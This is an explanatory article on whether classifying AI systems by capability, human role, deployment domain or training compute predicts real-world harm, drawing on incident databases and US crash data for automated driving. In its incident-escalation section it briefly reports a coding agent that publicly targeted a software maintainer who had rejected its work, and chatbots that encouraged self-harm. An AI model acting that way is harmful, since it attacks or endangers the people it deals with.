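# Which way of classifying AI systems best predicts real-world harm

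## What are the four ways of classifying an AI system?

Schemes for classifying artificial intelligence (AI) systems let lawmakers, companies and engineers treat some systems more strictly than others. Most schemes sort systems into classes by one of four properties: what the system can do, what role a human keeps while it works, where and for what purpose people use it, or how much computing power its developer used to train it. Each property is called an axis, and the classes along it are called tiers or levels.

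Grading machines this way predates modern AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of software agents that companies build for themselves, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Levels for cars followed in 2014, and in the 2020s AI developers and legislatures added tiers for general-purpose models. A product's tier can now determine whether it needs extra safeguards, outside review or neither. No known study has compared all four axes on one set of harm records, so the evidence on whether tiers match the harm that AI systems cause comes from separate sources on car crashes, incidents with software agents, legal risk categories and the short history of capability and compute limits.

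Three products show how differently the axes can classify the same system. The first is a car that can steer and hold its speed on motorways while the driver supervises. The second is a coding agent, software that writes and runs code towards a goal its user sets, built on a leading AI model. The third is a companion chatbot built on a small model that anyone can download. The placements below are illustrative.

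| Axis | Driver-assistance car | Coding agent | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Narrow skill; AI developers' tiers do not cover it | Upper tiers, for skill in cyberattack | Below the upper tiers |
| Human role | Driver supervises at all times | User steps in to approve or unblock | User takes part in every exchange |
| Deployment domain | Public roads, where an error can kill | Software development, usually outside the EU's list of high-risk uses | Private conversation, usually outside the EU's list |
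| Training compute | Outside legal limits, which cover general-purpose models | Probably above the limits | Below the limits |

The coding agent is the strictest case by capability, human role and compute, but the car ranks above it by deployment domain because a mistake at motorway speed can injure people within a second. A regulator who looked only at compute would investigate the agent but not the car or the chatbot.

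Level numbers are not comparable between schemes, even when the schemes classify along the same axis. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer, and puts coding agents such as Cognition's Devin at level four, "approver". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) presents this scale alongside one by Morris and colleagues, in which level three is AI as a "collaborator", with digital companions as an example. In Feng and colleagues' scale, "collaborator" is the user's role at level two.

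### The four axes

A **capability tier** is a class set by what a model can do in tests. The best-known examples come from frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a "High" threshold for models that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and a "Critical" threshold for models that could open unprecedented new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI holds back a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI applied the scheme in August 2026, when it stated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its upcoming model Astra. Anthropic, a rival developer, had paired capability levels with required safeguards in the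 first version of its own policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

A **human-role level** is a class defined by what a person still does while the system works. The driving levels below are the most widely used example. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that a developer can make separately from the model's capability and the environment it runs in. For example, a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a program that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody checking. Autonomy and capability can therefore vary separately, but how often they do in products on sale is an empirical question. If developers mostly give more capable models more freedom, it will be hard to separate the effects of the two in harm records.

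A **deployment domain** is the setting and purpose in which people use a system. The European Union's AI Act classifies systems this way when it lists high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Car engineers use a narrower version called the **operational design domain**, which is the set of conditions in which a manufacturer designs a driving system to work. These can include road type, speed, weather, time of day and location. For example, a vehicle might be designed to drive only on one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Legislators write the EU's list, but the manufacturer chooses the operational design domain, and its reasons need not be technical. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that defines the concept, includes revenue potential and risk management among the possible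 reasons.

**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and a compute threshold is a cutoff on that number set by law or policy. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, but they can't test a model's capabilities that early. However, compute measures only an input to training, so it doesn't change when someone connects the finished model to a bank account or offers it to teenagers.

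Compute and capability tiers usually describe a model, whereas human role and deployment domain describe a product in use. One company could run a coding agent and a companion chatbot on the same model. They would have the same compute figure but differ in nearly everything a user would notice. Harm happens to users and bystanders of products, so the accuracy of any forecast based on a model's tier depends on choices that other people make later.

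### The SAE levels of driving automation

SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued its driving levels in January 2014 as standard J3016. The levels divide what the standard calls the dynamic driving task: steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task does not include choosing the destination.

| Level | Name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who takes over on failure | Where it works |
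|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who must be ready to drive | Limited conditions |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
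| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typical human could drive |

Tellis's *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, written for a research project of six carmakers, sets out five yes-or-no questions that a designer can use to find a driving feature's automation level. A feature is Level 0 if it doesn't keep control of steering or speed over time, and Level 1 if it controls only one of them. A feature that controls both is Level 2 if the driver must supervise it in normal operation, and Level 3 if it needs no supervision but relies on the driver when something goes wrong. If it doesn't rely on the driver even then, it is Level 4 if it works only in some conditions and Level 5 if it works in all conditions.

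The person's job changes most between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car may steer itself for an hour, but the driver must still notice a lorry that has stopped ahead. At Level 3 the system monitors the road, and the person may stop supervising but must respond when the system signals them to take over. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the signal. At Level 4 nobody has to respond, because the system can bring the car to a stable stop by itself. Systems at Levels 3 to 5 are called automated driving systems (ADS).

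An automation level applies to a feature, and only while that feature is switched on. A car may have adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the vehicle in front, at Level 1 and a traffic-jam feature at Level 3, so its level can change several times during one commute. Counting crashes by level therefore requires knowing which features were running at the moment of impact, not just which ones the car had.

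The April 2021 text is still SAE International's latest edition. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) has the same technical content and is also still in its first edition. ISO/SAE began preparing a successor in August 2023.

The levels describe how driving is divided between person and machine, though readers often take them for a safety ranking. According to SAE International, Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3 or Level 2, and it would be wrong to call a feature unsafe because it falls short of Level 4. The levels also don't measure how well the person or the machine performs. Someone who falls asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car still counts as the person ready to take over. A prototype that its maker intends as Level 4 is still classified as Level 4 during road tests, even if a test driver supervises it throughout.

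The manufacturer assigns a feature's level as a statement of design intent, and the standard states that no complete set of tests could verify the assignment. This is reasonable for a shared vocabulary but a weakness for predicting crashes, since two features at the same level may differ greatly in how well they detect a pedestrian at dusk.

A second difficulty, also acknowledged in the standard, is that the levels combine a system's role and its operating conditions into one sequence "for simplicity", although the two are independent. Driverless airport shuttles, which have run on enclosed tracks for decades, are Level 4, while a Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather has a much harder driving task. Except at Levels 0 and 5, a full description of a feature therefore needs both its level and its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to operate in. Level 3 and 4 features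 are designed to prevent operation outside that domain, but the standard describes no such enforcement for Levels 1 and 2.

*A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the levels are formally only categories but that people widely read them as a ranking. It draws on a workshop with seven experts and a review of advertising and owner's manuals. Seven European volunteers cannot show how common this reading is. The advertising is better evidence, because some suppliers promote "Level 2+" systems even though the standard expressly rules out qualified or fractional levels. The paper proposes separating what a system can do, and where, from what the human must do.

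### Describing, assigning duties and forecasting

People can classify AI systems to describe them, to assign duties to those who build and use them, or to forecast harm. A classification's success at one of these tasks is weak evidence that it will succeed at another.

The driving levels are mainly descriptive. After a crash, investigators can use them to tell whether the driver or the system was supposed to be watching the road, and the levels would be just as useful for this if cars at every level crashed equally often. They seem less useful for setting precise obligations. Kim and colleagues found that policymakers use the levels to explain the technology to the public but use specific features when they draft rules. None of the Level 2 owner's manuals in the study, including those for Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, relied on the levels to tell drivers what to do.

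Frontier developers use thresholds mainly to assign duties. Requiring safeguards for a model that has never hurt anyone can be sensible if the harm it might cause is severe enough. But such a tier is hard to judge by its record, because if the safeguards work, models in the strictest tier may cause little harm and the tier's forecast will look wrong.

If a classification predicts harm, systems in a higher tier should go on to cause more harm, for the same amount of use, than systems in a lower one. A good predictor may be useless for the other two purposes. For example, many insurers price car cover partly by the driver's age, which helps to predict crashes but doesn't show who caused a particular one.

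### Incident, hazard, severity and exposure

Any comparison of tiers with harm depends on four terms that everyday speech tends to blur.

A **hazard** is a condition that could lead to harm in the wrong circumstances. Tellis lists four for cars: leaving the roadway, losing traction or stability, coming too close to a threatening object, and breaking traffic laws or norms. By definition, these hazards are the same at every level of automation. A higher level may change how often a car drifts out of its lane and who is expected to correct it, but drifting is dangerous at every level from 0 to 5. For a coding agent, unrestricted access to a company's live database is a hazard.

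An **incident** is an event in which the use of an AI system led to actual harm. If the agent deletes customers' records, the deletion is an incident. Some collections of incidents also include near misses and laboratory demonstrations, so their totals can't be compared with counts of actual harm.

**Severity** is how bad the harm was, from a dented bumper to a death. **Exposure** is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, such as miles driven or tasks run. Dividing incidents by exposure gives the incident rate. Suppose drivers cover 50 million miles with one feature and have 100 crashes, and cover 5 million miles with another and have 20. The first feature has five times as many crashes, but the second has twice the crash rate, at four per million miles instead of two. If the second feature only parks cars and its crashes are all scrapes, while some of the first feature's are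 fatal, the first may rank as more harmful once severity is counted.

Miles are a workable measure of exposure for cars, although the risk per mile differs between an empty motorway and a road past a school. Software has no equally obvious unit. A coding agent's exposure could be measured in tasks, hours or commands, and an agent that issues a thousand commands per task will look far safer per command than per task. For a companion chatbot, the unit could be messages or users, but messages are a poor unit for harm that builds up over months of conversation with one person.

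## How can one test whether a classification predicts harm?

Incident counts alone can't show whether a tier predicts harm, because they also depend on how much people use the systems, what safeguards surround them and which events reach a database.

### Four factors in expected harm

For any group of systems over a fixed period:

expected harm = exposure × chance of failure per use × chance that nobody catches the failure × average severity

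The third factor is the share of failures that get past both people and automatic safeguards, and the fourth is the average harm from those failures. With these definitions, the equation is true by arithmetic. It is introduced here to compare the four axes and is not an established model of AI risk. "Failure" also has to include deliberate misuse, since a voice-cloning tool can work as designed and still be used for fraud.

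Suppose a company gives a coding agent 1 million tasks a year. The agent makes a dangerous mistake on one task in 1,000, reviewers miss one mistake in ten, and each missed mistake costs $500 on average. The expected annual loss is $50,000. The company then switches to a model that makes half as many mistakes, but it also relaxes its reviews, and reviewers now miss half of the mistakes. The expected annual loss rises to $125,000, although the model has improved.

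| Axis | Factor it mainly affects | How |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Chance of failure, and severity | A better model fails less often at a given task but can do more damage through a failure or misuse |
| Human role | Chance that nobody catches the failure | A person who checks each action can stop some mistakes |
| Deployment domain | Severity | The same error matters more in a hospital than in a game |
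| Training compute | None directly | Compute affects harm only through what the model can do |

Greater capability can increase or reduce harm, so we can't predict from theory alone whether harm rises with capability tier. Differences in exposure complicate every comparison, because people tend to use better systems more and trust them with harder work.

### Why counts mislead

Ranking a whole set of tiers by count can give the opposite order from ranking them by rate, as with the two driving features compared earlier. These figures are invented.

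| Tier | Incidents | Uses | Incidents per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 100 million | 0.5 |
| Middle | 30 | 30 million | 1 |
| High | 20 | 5 million | 4 |

The low tier has the most incidents, but the high tier is eight times as dangerous per use. The rates show whether the tiers track danger, though an agency planning next year's investigations may care more about the totals.

Real incident counts can mislead in the same way. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examined chatbots' responses to US users who sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported cases, rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Over the same period, the estimated number of such conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million, and the estimated number in which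 the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share of bad responses therefore fell from about 60% to a third while the number of reports grew sixfold.

These estimates count bad responses, not injuries, and they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues simulated the uncertainty and found only a 59% probability that exposure had risen while harm per conversation had fallen.

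Their estimate for automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5) similarly shows crash reports, which a US federal order requires, rising from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The mileage is less certain than the crash count because the 2025 figure depends on announcements by the robotaxi company Waymo and on an assumed market share, the average of 49% and 68%. Using either share alone would put the 2025 rate at roughly 4.4 or 7.5, so the rate still falls, but it is unclear by how much.

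Exposure is harder to estimate for deliberate misuse, because attackers don't disclose their attempts and failed attacks often go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in harm per attempt for either deepfake scams or AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms.

### What a good axis should do

If a classification predicts harm, incident rates should rise from each tier to the next by more than chance would produce. Twenty incidents in 5 million uses is a rate of four per million, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4 to 6.2. Two incidents in 500,000 uses is the same rate, but the interval is about 0.5 to 14.

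**Systems should differ more between tiers than within them.** A common measure divides the variation between tier averages by the total variation among systems. Suppose three products in a low tier have harm rates of 0.5, 1 and 4.5 per million uses, and three in a high tier have rates of 1, 2 and 6. The tier accounts for only 6% of the variation among the six products, even though the tier averages of 2 and 3 appear to pass the first test. A buyer would therefore learn little about any one product from its tier.

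**The tiers should rank harmful systems above harmless ones.** The usual measure of this is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful system is in a higher tier than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose four harmful systems are in tiers 3, 3, 2 and 1, and of six harmless ones, two are in tier 2 and four in tier 1. Of the 24 possible pairs, the harmful system ranks higher in 16 and ties in six, so the AUC is (16 + 3) / 24, or 0.79.

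The AUC does not measure how severe each harm was. It also tends to be higher for any axis that tracks popularity, because a product with 100 million users is more likely to have at least one incident than an equally risky product with 1,000. Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing systems with similar exposure, or by classing a system as harmful only when its incident rate passes a set level.

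**The classification should work on new data.** Almost any scheme can be made to fit the incident record if its tier boundaries are drawn after reading that record. A fair test fixes the boundaries and each system's tier first, then checks them against later incidents. Matching those incidents to systems by product name can mislead. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, caution that a system named in 2022 may be technically different from one with the same name in 2026.

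### Confounding and direct standardisation

Tiers can also differ in harm because of some other factor that varies with them, which is called confounding. Suppose customers use both the supervised and unsupervised versions of an assistant for drafting letters and for medical advice. The figures are invented.

| Version | Incidents per million uses, letters | Incidents per million uses, medicine | Share of use in medicine | Overall rate |
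|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 1 | 10 | 90% | 9.1 |
| Unsupervised | 2 | 20 | 10% | 3.8 |

The unsupervised version is twice as dangerous for each purpose, yet its overall rate is less than half as high, because customers mostly use it for letters. Direct standardisation removes the distortion by giving both versions the same mix of purposes:

standardised rate of tier k = w₁ × r(k,1) + w₂ × r(k,2) + … + wₙ × r(k,n)

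Here r(k,j) is the incident rate of tier k in setting j, and wⱼ is the share of use that the analyst assigns to setting j in every tier. The shares sum to 1. With half the use in each setting, the supervised version scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 and the unsupervised version scores 11.

The method needs data on incidents and exposure for every combination of tier and setting. If nobody uses the unsupervised version in medicine, there is no rate for that combination. The method also corrects only for measured factors. Different weights can change the size of the gap between tiers, or reverse it if the tiers rank differently in different settings.

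Whether to standardise depends on the question. An insurer forecasting next year's claims may prefer raw rates, because next year's customers will probably use the products in much the same way. A regulator deciding whether to require supervision needs standardised rates. Adjustment can also remove a real effect. If developers give more capable models more freedom and that freedom causes accidents, holding freedom constant hides one way capability leads to harm.

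### Strict rules and rare catastrophes

Effective safeguards can make a high-risk tier look safer than a lower-risk one. Suppose systems in the high-risk tier would cause 10 incidents per million uses without special safeguards, and the safeguards prevent nine of them. If the lower tier, which lacks these safeguards, has two incidents per million uses, its observed harm is higher, even though the classification ranked the underlying danger correctly.

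Comparing similar systems before and after a rule takes effect, or in places with and without it, can help to separate the danger of the systems from the protection the rule provides. Records of failures that safeguards stopped would help too, but the AI Incident Database mostly excludes them. Under Atherton and McGregor's guidance, a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not count as near harm, although one that moves dangerously until a worker cuts its power does.

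Reporting duties can create the opposite error. The EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents from providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and from providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Mengesha and colleagues note that the authorities receiving these reports have no mandate to publish them. If they did, the strictest tiers could look more harmful because their incidents were more likely to be on record.

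Even with better reporting, a few years of records can't reliably test predictions about rare catastrophes. Suppose a class of systems causes a disaster once every 50 years on average, and each disaster kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 200 deaths a year, but a five-year record has about a 90% chance of showing none. Frontier developers' capability tiers mostly concern harms of this kind, so a record without disasters is only weak evidence that such a tier is wrong. Near misses and tests of whether a model could cause the harm are more informative, although neither measures how often the harm will happen.

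### What the incident databases record

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a causal role, so its totals include events that hurt nobody. Editors record the developer, the deployer, who was harmed and which systems were involved. Outside groups have added their own coding schemes, the most relevant of which comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET coded nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped.

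The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* defines the scheme's three levels of autonomy. At Level 1, the system operates without simultaneous human oversight. At Level 2, a person watches the system and can override it in real time. At Level 3, the system only makes suggestions, and a person chooses whether to follow them. A higher number means less autonomy, the reverse of the driving levels.

The charts also count the coded incidents by sector, with 82 in information and communication, 28 in transport and storage, 15 in health and social work and seven in finance and insurance. These counts show where reported incidents happened, but they can't be used to rank the sectors by danger because nobody knows how many AI decisions each sector made. CSET left the severity of harm to future versions of its framework.

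The MIT AI Incident Tracker fills part of this gap. It uses language models to classify the incidents in the AI Incident Database, 1,600 of them according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, and adds none of its own. The tracker rates severity on five levels in each of 13 categories of harm, according to the Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*. It also assigns a risk level under the EU AI Act and records whether a human or an AI caused the risk, which is different from how autonomous the system was.

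These labels are noisy. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), an early account of the tool, estimates from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU risk level, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One model matched both scores after the team revised its instructions, but the team used the same ten incidents to write the revisions.

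Random errors in either label usually make a classification look less predictive than it is. Hindsight could make it look more predictive. The tracker's raters assign the EU risk level from reports that also describe the harm, so a shocking outcome may nudge them towards a higher tier. A fair test would hide the outcome from whoever assigns the tier.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger monitor that finds cases automatically in the news. In 2026 it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm. Language models add details such as severity, type of harm and industry, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor gathers articles about an event for only four days, so a lawsuit or investigation months later may enter the data as a separate incident.

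Incident reports may come to include better fields. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduced 88 candidate criteria to 29. The candidates covered severity, economic sector, the AI model and how autonomously the system acts. AIAAIC, an independent repository of incidents and controversies, lists each system's name, purpose and sector.

None of these four sources records exposure, meaning how much a system is used. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. Aviation has such a measure in passenger miles, and the AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Narrower collections, such as the Agent Incident Registry for software agents, can describe one kind of product in more detail, but calculating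 a rate from them also requires a measure of exposure.

News reports also often omit which model a product used, and editors of the AI Incident Database are instructed not to guess the developer. To test whether capability or compute tiers predict harm, a researcher would have to identify the model and then find its test scores or training compute elsewhere.

Coverage also differs between tiers. Before a database can include a harm, someone must notice it, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it. Mengesha and colleagues expect a fatal robotaxi crash to clear these steps easily, but not a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. They argue that stable biases largely cancel out when analysts compare the same kind of harm over time. This does not help comparisons between tiers, because harms from a famous chatbot and an obscure hiring tool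 are not equally likely to be recorded, even in the same year.

### Harms that incident rules miss

Any count of incidents also depends on rules about what qualifies as an incident and how serious it is. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs international action and applies them to ten documented cases. An assessor first asks whether AI helped to cause the event and whether the event falls within scope. A few kinds of event, such as AI assistance with biological weapons, trigger escalation immediately, even if no one has been hurt. The remaining criteria cover links to earlier incidents, the type and severity of harm, spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses.

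Five cases met the criteria for escalation, including a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code. Two led to a lower-level alert, including one in which a coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The other three were discarded, including an alleged ricin plot in which AI involvement was unconfirmed.

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear cause and less well on harm that accumulates. In one case, the image generator in the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. In another, OpenAI's figures implied that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Single images or conversations fell below the threshold for escalation, and both cases escalated only because one criterion lets assessors group related events.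 Even with events grouped, neither case reached the "severe" level in any single category under the scale's quantified definitions, so the result depended partly on judgement.

Gomez and colleagues found no comparable grouping rule in California's law on frontier AI, whose thresholds include death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A companion chatbot could worsen thousands of users' mental health over several months without causing a reportable event, so a classification that put the chatbot in its lowest tier would look accurate.

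The framework leaves out autonomy level, sector and deployment environment. According to Gomez and colleagues, autonomy alone doesn't justify escalation, and a severe incident deserves the same response in any sector. This reasoning is weak evidence against using autonomy or sector to predict harm, because the framework's criteria sort incidents that have already happened. The exercise also can't provide an error rate, because the ten cases were deliberately chosen to cover particular risks and there was no independent answer key.

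For continuous harms, the paper proposes measuring the normal level and responding to abnormal increases, as banks do with fraud losses. This would require agreed categories of harm and a steady supply of usage data, most of which AI developers hold privately.

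## Do crash rates follow the levels of driving automation?

Cars offer the best available test of classifying AI systems by the human's role. They have an accepted unit of exposure, miles driven, and companies in the United States must report many of the crashes that happen while automation is in use. The evidence does not show that crash rates rise with the level of automation. Waymo's Level 4 driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers in the same cities, while studies of Level 2 cars have found no clear benefit from the automation. There is almost nothing to measure for Levels 3 and 5.

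### The Standing General Order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, issued its Standing General Order in June 2021 and has amended it three times. The order applies only to the manufacturers and operators that it names, not to ordinary drivers. It named 106 companies in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). A named company must report certain crashes on public roads if the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. The triggers below come from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025.

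| Result of the crash | Level 2 | ADS (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Any vehicle needs towing | No report | Report within five days |
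| Property damage above $1,000 | No report | Monthly report |
| Property damage of $1,000 or less | No report | Monthly report if the ADS vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

A company that fails to report risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day. NHTSA requires more reporting from ADS companies because their systems do the whole driving task.

The definitions are broad. A system counts as engaged even if it rejected the driver's attempt to switch it on, and prototypes count, as they do under the SAE standard. The rules were broader before the 2025 amendment, when ADS companies had to report any physical contact and Level 2 manufacturers had to report crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Counts from before and after June 2025 therefore differ for both groups, even if the number of crashes stayed the same.

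### Counts by level

NHTSA expects about 3,704 Level 2 crash reports a year and about 5,425 reportable ADS crashes. It made both estimates to work out the cost of the paperwork. The Level 2 figure is consistent with the number of reports arriving under the current rules. The ADS figure looks more like a projection, since it is over five times the 1,021 reports that Mengesha and colleagues counted for 2025.

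The ADS total is higher because it includes 2,615 expected reports of minor crashes that a Level 2 manufacturer would not have to report. Under the five-day rules, which are nearly the same for both groups, Level 2 has the higher expected total, with 3,704 reports compared with 2,810 for ADS. Neither comparison measures risk per mile, because the order does not require companies to report mileage.

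Companies also differ in how they find out about crashes. A robotaxi operator runs its own fleet and has detailed sensor recordings. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and many send little data back, so a manufacturer may not hear of a crash unless the owner complains. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a manufacturer with good data links may report more crashes than its rivals for this reason alone. That may partly explain an early and much-repeated result, reported in 2022 by the Boston television station WHDH, that 273 of the first 367 dated Level 2 crashes involved Teslas.

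The reports can be incomplete, too. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) covered 392 Level 2 crashes, but companies had reported how severe the injuries were for only 98 of them. Some companies had also labelled Level 2 systems as ADS, or ADS as Level 2.

Headlines based on these counts can be badly misleading. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Half of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Crashes Are Waymos* (2026) reported that Waymo vehicles accounted for just over half of 2,150 incidents and called the figure concerning. The headline misclassifies driverless cars as driver assistance, and Waymo's share reflects how much it drives and how much it must report.

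Many of the reported crashes also provide little evidence of how well the automation drives. In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (2026), Wiacek and a team at NHTSA reviewed 1,493 ADS crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. The automated vehicle was standing still in about 60% of the crashes with the system engaged. In 97% of the 446 rear-end crashes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, another vehicle ran into the automated one.

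### The IIHS study of Waymo

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently estimate a Level 4 crash rate in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. They began with 1,692 records that ADS companies had filed for July 2021 to December 2024, and removed duplicates to get 977 incidents. They then dropped 239 that happened off public roads, occurred while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. They also dropped two that had no usable description, which left 736.

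Most of those 736 were too minor to compare with crashes in police records. Human drivers rarely report a scraped bumper to the police, and they fail to report about a third of crashes that injure someone. The three researchers therefore read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side. At least two had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and treated both groups, 22% of the total, as police-reportable. The companies' reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the "yes" cases but only 16% of the "no" cases, which suggests that the sorting was reasonable.

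Only Waymo publishes enough mileage to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. Its cars had 89 of the police-reportable crashes, and 64 of those happened with no human driver on board, over about 50 million driverless miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the company, gives the mileage. For human drivers, Teoh and colleagues used police-reported crashes over about 222 billion miles in the same urban areas and years, leaving out motorways because Waymo did not yet run driverless cars there.

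| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo rate ÷ human rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Running into the car in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
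| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Fatal | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | – |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate and its injury rate was 81% lower, although the gap varied widely between cities. The biggest difference was in running into the car ahead, which is usually the fault of the driver behind. The cyclist figure is based on only three crashes, so Waymo could be either much better or much worse than people on this measure.

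The result depends on the screening. Counting all 372 public-road crashes reported for Waymo's driverless cars gives a rate of about 7.4 per million miles, almost twice the human figure, while counting only the 25 that the researchers were confident about gives 0.5. The researchers knew they were judging driverless cars, so some bias is possible, but it would have to be very large to change the conclusion. Waymo would match the human rate only if about 203 of the 372 crashes were police-reportable, more than three times as many as the researchers found.

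The injury result is less certain than it looks. Companies did not report injury severity in seven of the 64 crashes. Counting all seven as injury crashes would raise Waymo's rate to 0.42, still about 72% below the human rate. Also, 31 of the 64 cars were empty, so some of the reduction comes from carrying fewer people rather than from better driving.

We can conclude very little from the absence of deaths. At the human rate, we would expect about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, with roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing none.

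Teoh and colleagues also point out that a lower crash rate than the average driver's does not make a service "safe", since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo has published more recent numbers, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (0.67 against 3.77 per million miles) and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death, about three compared with the 58 expected from its human benchmark.

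Waymo takes its crash data from the reports it files under the Standing General Order and lists the crashes publicly so that others can check its calculations. Its human benchmark uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, again excluding motorways. Waymo weights this benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense areas with more crashes. It also raises the benchmark for injury crashes to account for the 32% that people don't report to the police.

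Without the second adjustment, the benchmark would fall to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction would shrink from 82% to about 74%. Waymo did not apply this adjustment to the benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries, where unreported crashes are probably less common.

Both of Waymo's injury rates are more than twice those in the IIHS study, partly because the company counts minor injuries that the IIHS researchers thought nobody would have reported. The two percentages still agree almost exactly, which is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on how one handles unreported crashes. It is weaker evidence that the raw data are accurate, because both analyses use Waymo's mileage and crash reports.

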